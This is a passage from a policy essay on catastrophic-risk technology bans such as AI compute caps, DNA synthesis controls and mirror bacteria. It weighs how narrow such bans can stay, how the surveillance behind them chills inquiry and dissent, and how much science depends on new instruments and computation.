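Biology has no equivalent of a cap on operations, so nobody can do the same calculation for it, but cheaper tools create the same pressure. One example is DNA synthesis, which means making genetic sequences to order. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell it as a service, so that not just anybody could buy a machine. This would be easy while the machines were expensive and hard to use. If they became cheap, the enforcer would have to stop laboratories from owning a basic tool of genetics, even though almost all of them wanted it for harmless work. Bostrom also asks inventors to think twice before speeding up the development of such machines.

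A ban on mirror bacteria may be easier to keep narrow than bans on most other biological dangers. A mirror cell needs large working parts that no natural organism can supply, and hardly any other work requires a full set of them. An enforcer could restrict the last few steps towards assembling those parts and leave ordinary DNA synthesis alone. This would be wider than a ban on the finished cell but much narrower than a ban on synthetic biology. As far as anyone knows, superintelligence has no such distinctive ingredient. The chips and methods that might produce it are largely the ones that produce useful AI, which is why the MIRI draft has to impose restrictions so early in the development process.

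### Restrictions that stayed in one industry

In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, written to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that people exaggerate how disruptive a ban on advanced AI would be. They say most people would barely notice one, since few own dozens of top-end AI chips. They expect that ChatGPT would remain available but change less often, and they think medical AI could continue under supervision if it avoided dangerous generality. They add that a society worried about losing progress could speed it up in other fields, by building more nuclear power plants or letting biochemists do more experiments.

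Nuclear power is also the main example in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s, because regulators added requirements until new plants became uneconomical. The rules applied only in the United States, yet countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970. AI Impacts accepts that this probably slowed American economic growth. But growth and invention continued in other industries, and restricting nuclear power did not require a police state.

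This is good evidence that a society can lose much of one important technology and keep progressing, but weaker evidence that a ban can stay narrow forever. Power reactors remained huge, visible buildings, so regulators never had to search people's homes for them. Within the industry, the rules did keep expanding. Most of the global pauses that AI Impacts has found lasted about fifty years, which is short compared with a ban that has no end date.

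AI Impacts also argues that if governments paused AI for a long time, money and talented people would move to other fields, and algorithms would improve much more slowly. A cap on computation might also slow algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the most important algorithmic advances needed large amounts of computation to develop and test, and researchers could not simply have found them in small experiments and scaled them up.

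The yearly factor of 3 or 10 comes from a field with enormous budgets, most of which a ban would remove. If the factor fell to 1.2, an enforcer would have 25 years before anyone could match the original 10^24 result with a week's work on sixteen chips. This is a strong reply to the claim that a ban on AI must quickly turn into control of every computer, although even 25 years is short for a limit meant to last indefinitely. The reply works only if the ban already covers research, so it supports a ban that starts fairly broad and does not expand.

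### When protection lets a ban shrink

A ban can also become narrower if people find other ways to deal with the danger. This is the hope behind differential technological development, Bostrom's policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The policy can help even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because the order of invention still matters. Sandberg points out that vaccines did not have to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

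Sandberg describes several kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make the dangerous thing less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies limit the damage. Substitutes give people what they wanted in another way, as petroleum did when it replaced whale oil. For mirror bacteria, a substitute might be a cheap way to make mirror medicines without living cells. Companies would then have less reason to want the bacteria, which would make a ban easier to enforce. But better tools for making mirror molecules might also help someone build a mirror cell. Bostrom, who pictures inventions as balls in an urn, compares this kind of link to elastic bands between the balls, so that pulling out one drags others along.

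Better monitoring can also narrow a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the more reliably inspectors can tell dangerous uses of chips from harmless ones, the more uses they can allow. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring hardware inside the chips might take another two to five years to develop. With that hardware, owners could keep their chips wherever they liked, once they had replaced or refitted the old ones.

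Protection allows a ban to shrink only if it is reliable, affordable and in place before the danger. Some dangers may never have such protection. Scher and colleagues point out that even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may be ahead for a time. Protection can also be partial. A vaccine against mirror bacteria might save people but do nothing for wild animals and plants, so it would not justify letting anyone release the bacteria. But combined with a good detector, it might justify reopening some laboratory research that an earlier guardian had closed.

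## What the surveillance behind a ban does to inquiry and dissent

A guardian has to find out who is breaking a ban before it can stop them, and some dangers need far more surveillance than others. According to Bostrom, the amount depends on how long it would take someone to use the technology destructively, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. For now, mirror bacteria would take a long time to make, and the preparations would be visible and easy to tell apart from permitted work, so watching a few dozen laboratories and their suppliers could be enough.

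### Watching places and watching people

A large data centre is easy to watch because the building is huge and uses as much electricity as a town. DNA synthesis is easy to watch as long as most people order from a few companies. In both cases the monitoring falls on the facility's operators and their customers, so a historian or a preacher might never encounter it.

Restricting materials stops working when they are everywhere. In Bostrom's example of a nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery, no government could lock up all the glass, so it would have to watch people instead. He describes a system it might use, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time, including the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the tag sends the feed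 to a human "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer to explain or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. People may take the tag off only in places that have their own sensors.

Bostrom calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, the whole world could have them for less than 1 per cent of global GDP. He links them to cases where one person could destroy a city or even the world, and he does not recommend them for lesser dangers. If global warming were much worse, for instance, a state would not need to catch every polluter in the act, because emissions take time to build up and it could punish polluters afterwards. He says he is leaving the downsides of surveillance almost entirely aside.

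As equipment gets cheaper, a guardian may have to move from watching places to watching people, so the effects of surveillance on ordinary people matter more the longer a ban lasts.

### Why people give up things they are allowed to do

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because someone is watching or because they fear punishment. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney describes two explanations of it. In Frederick Schauer's, from 1978, people hold back because they are unsure what the law forbids and don't trust the courts to recognise that they are innocent. A biologist who wants to study mirror proteins, which are legal, may worry that an inspector will mistake the work for a step towards a mirror cell, and choose another subject. If she does, society loses her research on proteins as well as the research the ban was meant to stop.

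According to Daniel Solove, surveillance can make people conform even when they expect no punishment. They may avoid a subject because they don't want an official to label them deviant, or because the record might leak and embarrass them.

A guardian could reduce Schauer's kind of chill by publishing exactly what it forbids, but this may be dangerous. Bostrom gives the example of a government that bans nuclear research but could not explain why in any detail without giving away the secret. A precise list of the forbidden steps towards a mirror cell would also be partial instructions for making one. But if the guardian keeps the list vague, honest researchers have to guess what it covers.

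The other difficulty is false accusations, which become common when a system watches everybody. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 each year, it would flag 800,000, or a hundred for every real plotter. That happens to be the ratio of innocent people to plotters that Bostrom thinks the public would accept in prison after a few great cities had been destroyed.

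With freedom tags, most false alarms would lead only to an awkward conversation, but people would still learn what sets off the alarm and stop doing it.

At the same error rate, a system that watched only 5,000 biologists would make one false accusation every two years. The real rate would be higher, because lawful work in mirror biology looks much more like forbidden work than farming or accountancy does. Someone trying to show that the ban is unnecessary would look even more suspicious, because they would read the same papers and ask the same questions as someone trying to break it.

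### What people stopped reading after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013 newspapers published documents, leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden, which showed that the US National Security Agency was collecting telephone records and internet communications on an enormous scale. Until then, little good evidence existed about chilling effects. The US Supreme Court had dismissed challenges to surveillance in 1972 and 2013, partly because it thought the alleged effects were subjective or speculative. Surveys were weak evidence too, because people tend to say they care more about privacy than their behaviour suggests. After the leaks, 28 per cent of the American writers surveyed by PEN America, a writers' association, said they had curtailed or avoided some online activity, but nobody checked whether they had.

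Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, measured behaviour instead. He chose 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a list used by the US Department of Homeland Security, such as "dirty bomb" and "jihad", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by more than 30 per cent immediately after the leaks, but the article on Hamas distorted this figure because its views spiked during two conflicts in Gaza. Without that article, the fall was just under 25 per cent. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

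Views of English Wikipedia as a whole dropped by about 15 per cent at the same time, which leaves perhaps ten percentage points that surveillance could explain. Penney also compared the 30 most sensitive articles with other groups. Views of articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids, hardly changed. Views of articles about domestic security agencies fell by about 19 per cent in one version of the analysis, but not in another that corrected for the similarity between one month's figure and the next. Views of the terrorism articles fell by about a quarter in both versions.

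Penney acknowledges that he had no true control group and could not tell whether readers had found the same information elsewhere. His data also include only one earlier June, so a seasonal dip is hard to rule out. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, which would exaggerate the fall afterwards.

Penney also asked internet users to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to get into trouble with the government for reading about each topic, and how likely they were to avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was only 1.95 for getting into trouble and 2.62 for avoiding the topic. Apparently some people would stay away without expecting any trouble, which fits Solove's explanation better than Schauer's.

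Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect on Google searches, which Tucker summarised in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes 2014). They used weekly data from 2013 on 282 search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Independent raters judged whether each term might get the user into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. After the NSA revelations, American searches for terms that might cause trouble with the government fell by about 5 per cent. Abroad, people also searched less for personal terms unrelated to terrorism, such as "eating disorder". Marthews, who ran a privacy advocacy group, had expected an effect, but Tucker had expected none. Their data ended about six months after the revelations and could not show whether people had switched to other search engines.

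Most people carried on reading, so a fall of 5 or 10 per cent is far from the end of free inquiry. But a ban's critics might come from a very small group with unusual questions, and an average over millions of readers can't show whether such people were the ones who stopped.

### Informers in East Germany

Evidence about much heavier surveillance comes from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. In the 1980s about 1 per cent of the population were secret informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measured the effects of this surveillance on people after the regime had gone.

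The Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already different, so a simple comparison of heavily and lightly spied-on places would be misleading. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a Stasi district border. The district offices chose their own methods, while the central government decided almost everything else, so these counties could be alike in most ways and still have very different numbers of informers. The researchers used only the part of that difference that came from district-wide policy, then followed people according to where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

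An increase of one standard deviation in informers, more than a third of the average number, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations. It also reduced income by 84 euros a month and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Fewer people became self-employed, and people took less interest in politics. These effects appeared up to two decades after the informers stopped reporting.

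An earlier version of the study, described in IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, also found fewer patents per head in heavily spied-on counties. This result is the most relevant to scientific progress, but the economic case in the 2019 version rests on income, unemployment and self-employment. Both versions measure outcomes after reunification, so neither shows how much people invented while the Stasi was watching them.

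It is also hard to know how much of the damage came from being watched. The Stasi also kept people it suspected out of universities, blocked their promotions, punished their families and spread false stories to ruin reputations. A guardian that watched laboratories through sensors would do none of this and would not need to recruit people's friends as informers. Bostrom suggests that freedom tags might increase trust by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. The East German results don't refute him, because people there had good reason to suspect their neighbours, but they do show that the damage from a few decades of surveillance can last long after the surveillance ends.

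### Experiments behind a curtain

Much useful experimentation is slightly against the rules. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), the management researcher Ethan Bernstein studied a huge mobile phone factory in China where managers could see every worker. The workers had found faster ways to do their jobs but hid them when managers were near, because explaining them was more trouble than it was worth. When Bernstein curtained off some production lines, their output rose by 10 to 15 per cent. The workers behind the curtains could still see one another, so they could share improvements before anyone outside the group judged them.

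The factory workers were making phones to meet targets, so this is weak evidence about basic research. But scientists also try things they could not yet justify to an inspector. If a guardian recorded every step, they might stick to the protocol they had filed, even when the ban had nothing to do with their work.

The China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022, provides more direct evidence about scientists. It was meant to catch economic spies, but it also led to charges against academics for failing to disclose ties to China, and several of these cases collapsed. *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. It found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research. Very few people in this group had ever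 faced charges. These are reports of feelings, and scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer. Anti-Asian hostility during the pandemic probably also contributed. Even so, the fear reached far beyond the people accused, as Schauer's explanation predicts when the rules are unclear and innocent people have seen colleagues arrested.

### Whether moral dissent is more fragile than technical work

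Surveillance does not always slow innovation. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition in China. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest in their areas, and unrest then fell. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software for both the state and private customers, and were more likely to export it. The fall in dissent and the growth in technical work reinforced each other. But the study covers only one industry, which the government was paying, so it does not show that surveillance made Chinese scientists in general more inventive.

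This pattern should worry anyone who hopes that people will revise a ban wisely. A guardian's world might have excellent engineering but very little moral argument, and its rulers might take the engineering as proof that nothing was wrong.

Moral dissent may be more vulnerable to surveillance than scientific inquiry. A chemist whose work is legal can continue it while being watched, and others can check the results. But new moral views often start among people whom the law or respectable opinion condemns. Helping a slave escape was a crime in the United States, and sex between men was a crime in England until 1967. If the police had enforced these laws perfectly, many of the people whose lives helped persuade others to change them would have been in prison. The FBI watched Martin Luther King and used what it learned to try to discredit and blackmail him.

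A guardian that looked only for mirror bacteria would have no reason to monitor people's sexual or political lives. The danger comes from a system like the freedom tag, which would record them while looking for bombs. People would have to believe that the guardian, and whoever controlled it later, would ignore those records.

Dissent in East Germany nevertheless grew during the 1980s, despite the Stasi's efforts, and the regime fell in 1989. This shows that people can form and spread forbidden views under heavy surveillance. But the Stasi relied on human labour and, according to Tucker's *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, kept files on only a little more than a third of the population. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether dissent could grow under a guardian that could listen to every conversation.

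Nobody seems to have measured whether surveillance harms moral thinking more than technical thinking. The studies of Wikipedia and Google counted what people looked up, not whether they changed their minds about right and wrong. The fall in political interest in East Germany is closer evidence, but it measures participation rather than new ideas. It is reasonable to expect moral dissent to suffer more, because fewer people will pay for it and it has more to hide at the start, but this expectation rests mainly on historical examples.

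Surveillance might also produce dissenters who want civilisation destroyed. The astronomer Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian treatment drives some people to this, and that even well-meant policing could enlarge the group. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. The example is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how common such people would be. But a guardian would have to take even a small increase in their number seriously if one of them could cause a catastrophe.

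### Could a better watcher do less harm?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) proposes "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic dangers while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. By "provable" he means mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

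Nielsen observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the average citizen, yet companies like Apple seem to have done much less harm. He finds this encouraging. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no effective competition, and have rarely divided the work between people with different motives, so designers have hardly begun to try the obvious improvements. He offers these as directions to explore and has no finished design. Competition would be especially hard to arrange, because nobody could leave a worldwide guardian the way a dissatisfied customer can leave Apple, and Nielsen himself says surveillance tends towards monopoly.

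Cryptography can make some kinds of monitoring less intrusive. A DNA company could break each order into short pieces, scramble them, and compare them with a scrambled list of dangerous sequences. The screener would learn about matches without reading the rest of the order, and the company would not learn what was on the list. SecureDNA, a non-profit screening service, works roughly this way. This protects a researcher's unpublished ideas and keeps the list from serving as a recipe. But the researcher still can't see the list, so the uncertainty Schauer described remains. An appeals process that privately explained each refusal to the customer would reduce it.

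A guardian could go further and examine everything itself, telling a human only when it found a violation. This should weaken the chilling effect Solove described, since no official would know what anyone had been reading. It would do less to reduce the fear of false accusation, which depends on how often the guardian wrongly accuses people and how it then treats them.

The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that replacing human watchers with machines will be enough to prevent a chilling effect. Studies after the Snowden leaks found such an effect from mass digital surveillance, despite the view, considered in Tucker and Marthews's chapter, that it should bother people less than a police car by the road because it does not single them out. However, the people in those studies had just learned of a secret programme and had little reason to trust it. In *Algorithmic versus human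 surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek ran experiments in which people thought up ideas while either a person or an algorithm monitored and evaluated them. Those under the algorithm performed worse and criticised the monitoring more. In another experiment, people who imagined working under an algorithm objected less if its purpose was to help them improve. These were short tests with small stakes, and the algorithm judged everyone's performance, which a guardian that checked only for mirror cells would not do.

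People are likely to care about what a monitor can detect, as well as what it reports. People don't mind a smoke alarm in a bedroom, because it can't hear. To enforce a ban on mirror bacteria, a guardian might be able to use something similar, such as a sensor in a laboratory's waste pipe that reacts only to mirror-image DNA. The biologists could say whatever they liked near it about the ban. An AI that has to understand a conversation before deciding to ignore it is different, because its owners could later expand its list of violations, and everyone in the room would know that.

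## How far science depends on new instruments and computation

A ban can slow science even if nobody feels watched, because scientists may need the banned technology. A biologist who can't get synthetic DNA can still think and argue freely about genes, but can't do most of the usual experiments on them. How much a ban slows science therefore depends partly on how often discoveries come from new tools, and on how many of those tools the ban covers.

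### Tools or ideas

Historians and philosophers have long argued about whether theory or experiment comes first in science. Galison (1988), in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, traces the dispute to the 1920s, when philosophers called logical positivists tried to base all of science on observation. After the Second World War, their opponents put theory first. The most influential was Thomas Kuhn, who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. In Kuhn's account, summarised in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, scientists spend long, stable periods solving puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm, and occasionally replace it. If the biggest advances are new ways of thinking, losing some equipment might not matter much.

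The historian Derek de Solla Price gave more credit to equipment and the people who made it. According to an obituary from the Society for the History of Technology, his 1983 lecture "Of Sealing Wax and String" was about experimenters "with brains in their fingertips" who often brought about major breakthroughs. The lecture's title recalls the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who preferred what *The cult of the instrument* (2014) calls the sealing-wax-and-string approach to apparatus. Much earlier, in 1610, Galileo found Jupiter's moons without a theory that led him to look for them, because he had built a better telescope.

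Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) traces the history of particle physics through its detectors. Some physicists built detectors that produced pictures, such as cloud chambers, in which particles leave visible trails, while others built detectors that counted particles electronically. Galison argues that instruments, experiments and theories each have their own history, and that a break in one need not coincide with a break in the others, so physicists could change their theories and keep their detectors.

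The physicist Freeman Dyson contrasted Galison's book with Kuhn's. In a talk excerpted in *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions* (2022), he said that Kuhn had generalised from a single example, quantum mechanics. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), Dyson counted seven revolutions driven by concepts in 500 years and about twenty driven by tools. New concepts explain familiar things in a new way, while new tools reveal things that nobody has explained yet. In a 2012 essay in *Science*, discussed in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, Dyson concluded that science needs both concepts and tools and that Kuhn and Galison differ mostly in emphasis.

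Dyson's count depends on what he chose to call a revolution. In *Revolutionary Science*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) looked at several famous scientific revolutions and found that their causes varied and had no obvious structure in common.

### What Krauss counted

Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, tried to replace hand-picked examples with a full list. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) examines 761 major discoveries, made up of all 533 that won a science Nobel between 1901 and 2022 and 228 others from seven books that each list the hundred greatest scientists and their discoveries. Krauss used the main publication for each discovery to record how the scientists had worked.

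About 94 per cent of the discoveries used observation, 81 per cent tested a hypothesis and 75 per cent involved an experiment. The only feature they all shared was the use of a "sophisticated" method or instrument, meaning one that extends people's senses or powers of reasoning. This definition includes mathematics, so Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes counts as depending on a tool just as much as the discovery of a new particle does. A ban is unlikely to take away mathematics, so this result is little help in estimating how much a ban would hinder science.

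Krauss's *Discovery tools* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It counts a discovery as relying on a new method or tool if the method or tool was recently developed and the discoverers were the first to apply it to that problem. Under this rule, an old technique from physics can become a new tool in biology. Krauss's book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that every discovery paper relied on a new method or tool. If every discovery meets the rule, it may be too loose to show what sets discoveries apart.

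The larger problem is that the sample contains only successes. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 teams in a field buy the newest microscope, and ten teams make major discoveries. Even if the microscope made no difference, we would expect nine of those ten teams to have it. Finding out whether it helped would require comparing the success rates of teams with and without it. Krauss compares the inventors of prize-winning methods with other Nobel winners, but both groups succeeded.

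In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) used a machine-learning classifier on more than 3 million papers to identify those whose main contribution was a new method. These made up between 30 and 50 per cent of papers at every level of citation, from the top 1 per cent to the bottom 1 per cent, so inventing a method clearly doesn't guarantee attention. The study doesn't directly test how far science depends on new tools, since a paper can use a new tool without contributing one, but it shows that a list of triumphs can mislead by leaving out the new methods that were rarely cited.

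A better argument for tools than any count is that nobody could have seen a cell without a microscope, however clever they were. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) reports that about one in six major discoveries involved a lucky moment, but that the luck usually came soon after someone built a tool that made the observation possible. Other people with the same tool could have made the same discovery. The argument is convincing for things too small, faint or distant for human senses, but much less so for a theory like natural selection.

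### Ninety-nine years of waiting for gravitational waves

Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916. According to general relativity, heavy bodies that accelerate around each other send out ripples that stretch and squeeze space. He worked this out without a laboratory but had no way to check it, and in 1936 he briefly concluded that the waves did not exist. Physicists argued until the late 1950s about whether the waves carried energy.

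The first good evidence for gravitational waves was indirect. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor used a radio telescope to find two collapsed stars orbiting each other, and over the following years the orbit shrank at the rate Einstein's theory predicted. LIGO, a pair of American observatories about 3,000 kilometres apart, first detected the waves directly in September 2015. Each observatory splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two arms four kilometres long, and compares the light that returns. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by different amounts. Krauss notes that LIGO had to measure a change of about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton.

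LIGO's detection of gravitational waves took an extremely steady laser, and nobody had a laser before 1960. It also took pumps that could hold about 10,000 cubic metres at roughly a trillionth of normal air pressure, because stray gas would disturb the light. Engineers hung 40-kilogram mirrors on glass fibres to isolate them from tremors in the ground. Computers compared the data with about 250,000 predicted signals, since the real one lasted only a fifth of a second and was easy to miss in the noise. Physicists needed simulations of two black holes merging to predict the signal's shape, and nobody got one to work until 2005. An earlier, less sensitive version of LIGO had run for years and found nothing.

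Both sides of the old dispute can cite LIGO's detection of gravitational waves. Nobody would have spent over a billion dollars on LIGO without a theory that predicted the waves. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, finds that 53 years of physics Nobels fit Kuhn's distinction between discoveries that theory predicted and those that surprised scientists. Gravitational waves were the predicted kind, but theory alone could not settle whether they were real.

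The case also shows how hard it is to predict what a ban on a general tool would prevent. The laser grew out of the maser, which does the same thing with microwaves. Charles Townes built the maser in 1954 with no particular use in mind. An official deciding that year whether to ban it could not have foreseen that a ban might prevent eye surgery with lasers, fibre-optic cables and the detection of gravitational waves.

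There might have been a serious reason to forbid lasers, because they can enrich uranium. Relatives of the centrifuge and the particle accelerator can too. Lasers, centrifuges and particle accelerators are all among the ten tools that Krauss found had led to the most Nobel-winning discoveries. A broad ban in 1910 on anything that might help separate uranium isotopes could have deprived science of all three. Governments instead put controls on enrichment equipment, and hospitals and universities kept their centrifuges.

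### Protein structures, from crystals to AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. By the early 1970s, experiments had shown that for many proteins the order of the amino acids is enough to fix the shape. Anyone who knew the order could therefore calculate the shape in principle, but there were far too many possible shapes to try.

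Biologists measured the shapes one at a time instead, mostly by X-ray crystallography. They grew a crystal of the protein, fired X-rays at it and worked out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. John Kendrew's team published the first structure, of a muscle protein, in 1958. According to Google DeepMind (2024), a single structure can take years and cost about $100,000. By 2020 a public archive held roughly 170,000 structures, which would cost about $17 billion at that price.

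DeepMind trained its AlphaFold 2 system on this archive and on protein sequence databases filled by cheap DNA sequencing. In a blind contest in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments. The public AlphaFold database now contains 200 million predicted structures. Biologists could never have crystallised that many proteins, though the predictions don't entirely replace measurement, especially for proteins that change shape as they work.

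DeepMind trained an AlphaFold model on 128 processor cores for about eleven days, using at most 7.5 × 10^21 operations. That is below the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval, although developing the system took many other runs.

The draft's restrictions on research would have been more of a problem. AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 as a way to translate text. If governments had banned research on better general-purpose AI in 2016, they could have exempted biology and still lost AlphaFold 2, because the crucial idea came from people who weren't working on biology. An exemption for useful applications doesn't protect the general research that makes them possible.

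The case also depended on fifty years of laboratory measurement. More computing could not have made up for an empty archive.

### Why standing still would mean slowing down

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much progress each researcher produces in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

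"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the yearly percentage growth of some result, such as crop yields, divided by the number of researchers. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in computer chips by the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown by about 35 per cent a year. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity, the growth produced per researcher, therefore fell by nearly 7 per cent a year. They also found falls in farming and medicine, and in the American economy as a whole research productivity halved about every 13 years.

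If the number of chip researchers had stopped rising while their productivity kept falling at that rate, growth of 35 per cent a year would have halved in about ten years and dropped to 4 or 5 per cent after thirty.

These falls in research productivity happened while new tools kept arriving. Chip engineers got better microscopes, better machines for printing circuits, and faster computers for designing the next chip. Without new tools, productivity would presumably have fallen faster, though nobody knows by how much. New tools also open new fields, where the easy discoveries have not yet been made. Krauss found that Nobel-winning methods were more likely than other Nobel-winning discoveries to start a new field. Without new fields, researchers would have to keep working in the old ones, where each discovery would take increasing effort.

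The size of the fall depends on measuring progress in percentages. Going from a million transistors to two million counts the same as going from a billion to two billion, although the second step adds a thousand times as many. The economist Thomas Philippon has argued that economy-wide productivity grows by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages, which would make the decline look less severe. But the number of researchers has risen so much that, even with constant growth, each one contributes less than before.

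Counting papers gives the opposite impression. *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?* (Matthews, 2025) quotes the information scientist Vincent Larivière, who calculates that papers per researcher roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023.

### Which fields a ban would reach

Three kinds of ban seem plausible: a worldwide limit on large computing clusters, a ban on making DNA to order, and a ban on artificial systems that copy themselves. Nobody has measured how these would affect each field, so the table gives rough judgments based on the equipment each field uses.

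| Field | Limit on large clusters | Ban on DNA synthesis | Ban on artificial self-replicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, geology, most mathematics | Barely notices | Barely notices | Barely notices |
| Climate science, cosmology | Slows | Barely notices | Barely notices |
| Chemistry, materials science | Slows a little | Barely notices | Barely notices |
| Molecular biology, genetics | Slows a little | Mostly stops | Barely notices |
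| Vaccines and new drugs | Slows | Slows a lot | Barely notices |
| Research on the origin of life | Barely notices | Slows | Partly stops |
| Building artificial cells | Slows a little | Mostly stops | Stops |
| Research on the most capable AI | Stops | Barely notices | Barely notices |

Almost every science uses computers, but few need enormous ones. Krauss and colleagues found that papers contributing new methods rose from about 20 per cent of the literature in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2019, with the sharpest rise in the early 1990s. They attribute this largely to affordable personal computers, the early internet and statistical software. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. A limit on giant clusters would not affect these tools, whereas a limit on ordinary computers would damage nearly every field.

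Climate scientists and cosmologists are more exposed to limits on computing because they run huge simulations. In less than twelve days, a supercomputer that does 10^18 operations a second would reach 10^24 operations, the cap for AI training in MIRI's draft. Their work could continue only if the enforcer licensed it or could tell it apart from AI training.

A limit on computing also does more harm to science as scientists come to rely on AI. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that many scientists used language models for everyday tasks such as coding and editing. Far fewer centred their research on AI, it said, but the number was rising fast. Even mathematics is more exposed to such a limit than it was, since large AI systems helped to prove some of its most famous conjectures in 2026.

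A complete ban on DNA synthesis would badly damage biology, because the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a trace of DNA millions of times, needs short pieces of synthetic DNA to start the copying. Doctors use PCR to diagnose infections, and ecologists use it to find out which fish live in a river. Synthesis also helps developers make vaccines. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published. If a few licensed companies could still fill orders, most of this work would continue, with some delay.

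The effect of a ban on self-replicating systems depends on how the term is defined. A ban on cells built from scratch would end a small field and interfere with research on how life began, because some researchers studying that question try to make molecules that copy themselves. A ban carelessly worded to cover every engineered organism would close the factories that have used modified bacteria to make insulin since the 1980s. A ban on mirror bacteria alone would stop less work than any of the bans in the table, and would affect almost only the few people who study how to build such bacteria.

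### How much the existing instruments have left

Scientists would keep the tools they already have. *Science of science* points out that no major method used across many fields, such as statistics or X-ray analysis, has ever been entirely discarded. Researchers extend and combine old methods, and many combinations remain untried. Krauss, for example, suggests combining chromatography, which separates the substances in a mixture, with machine learning to predict the structures of new compounds. AlphaFold is an encouraging precedent, since most of the structures it was trained on had been public for years.

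New tools can also be cheap. Krauss estimates that six of the ten tools that led to the most Nobel-winning discoveries each cost less than $1,000 to develop, in 2025 prices. Ernest Lawrence built his first working particle accelerator in 1929 for about $25, or $467 today. Inventors like him could still do a lot under bans on large or dangerous equipment. But all ten tools date from 1985 or earlier. The cheap ones may have been the easiest to invent, and particle physicists now need accelerators that cost billions of dollars.

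Useful tools sometimes come from research that no ban would cover. In the 1960s, biologists collecting bacteria from Yellowstone's hot springs found a species that thrives at 70 °C. One of its enzymes survives the heating that PCR requires, which helped make the technique practical.

Much theory needs hardly any equipment. In Krauss's sample, 6 per cent of the major discoveries involved neither observation nor experiment, including Penrose's proof and the Nash equilibrium, a central idea in game theory. That share probably understates the importance of theory, because Nobel committees tend to wait for evidence. Penrose waited 55 years for his prize. But theorists without instruments can work for a very long time without learning whether they are right. Physicists have worked on string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, since the 1970s, and no experiment has yet confirmed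 it or ruled it out.

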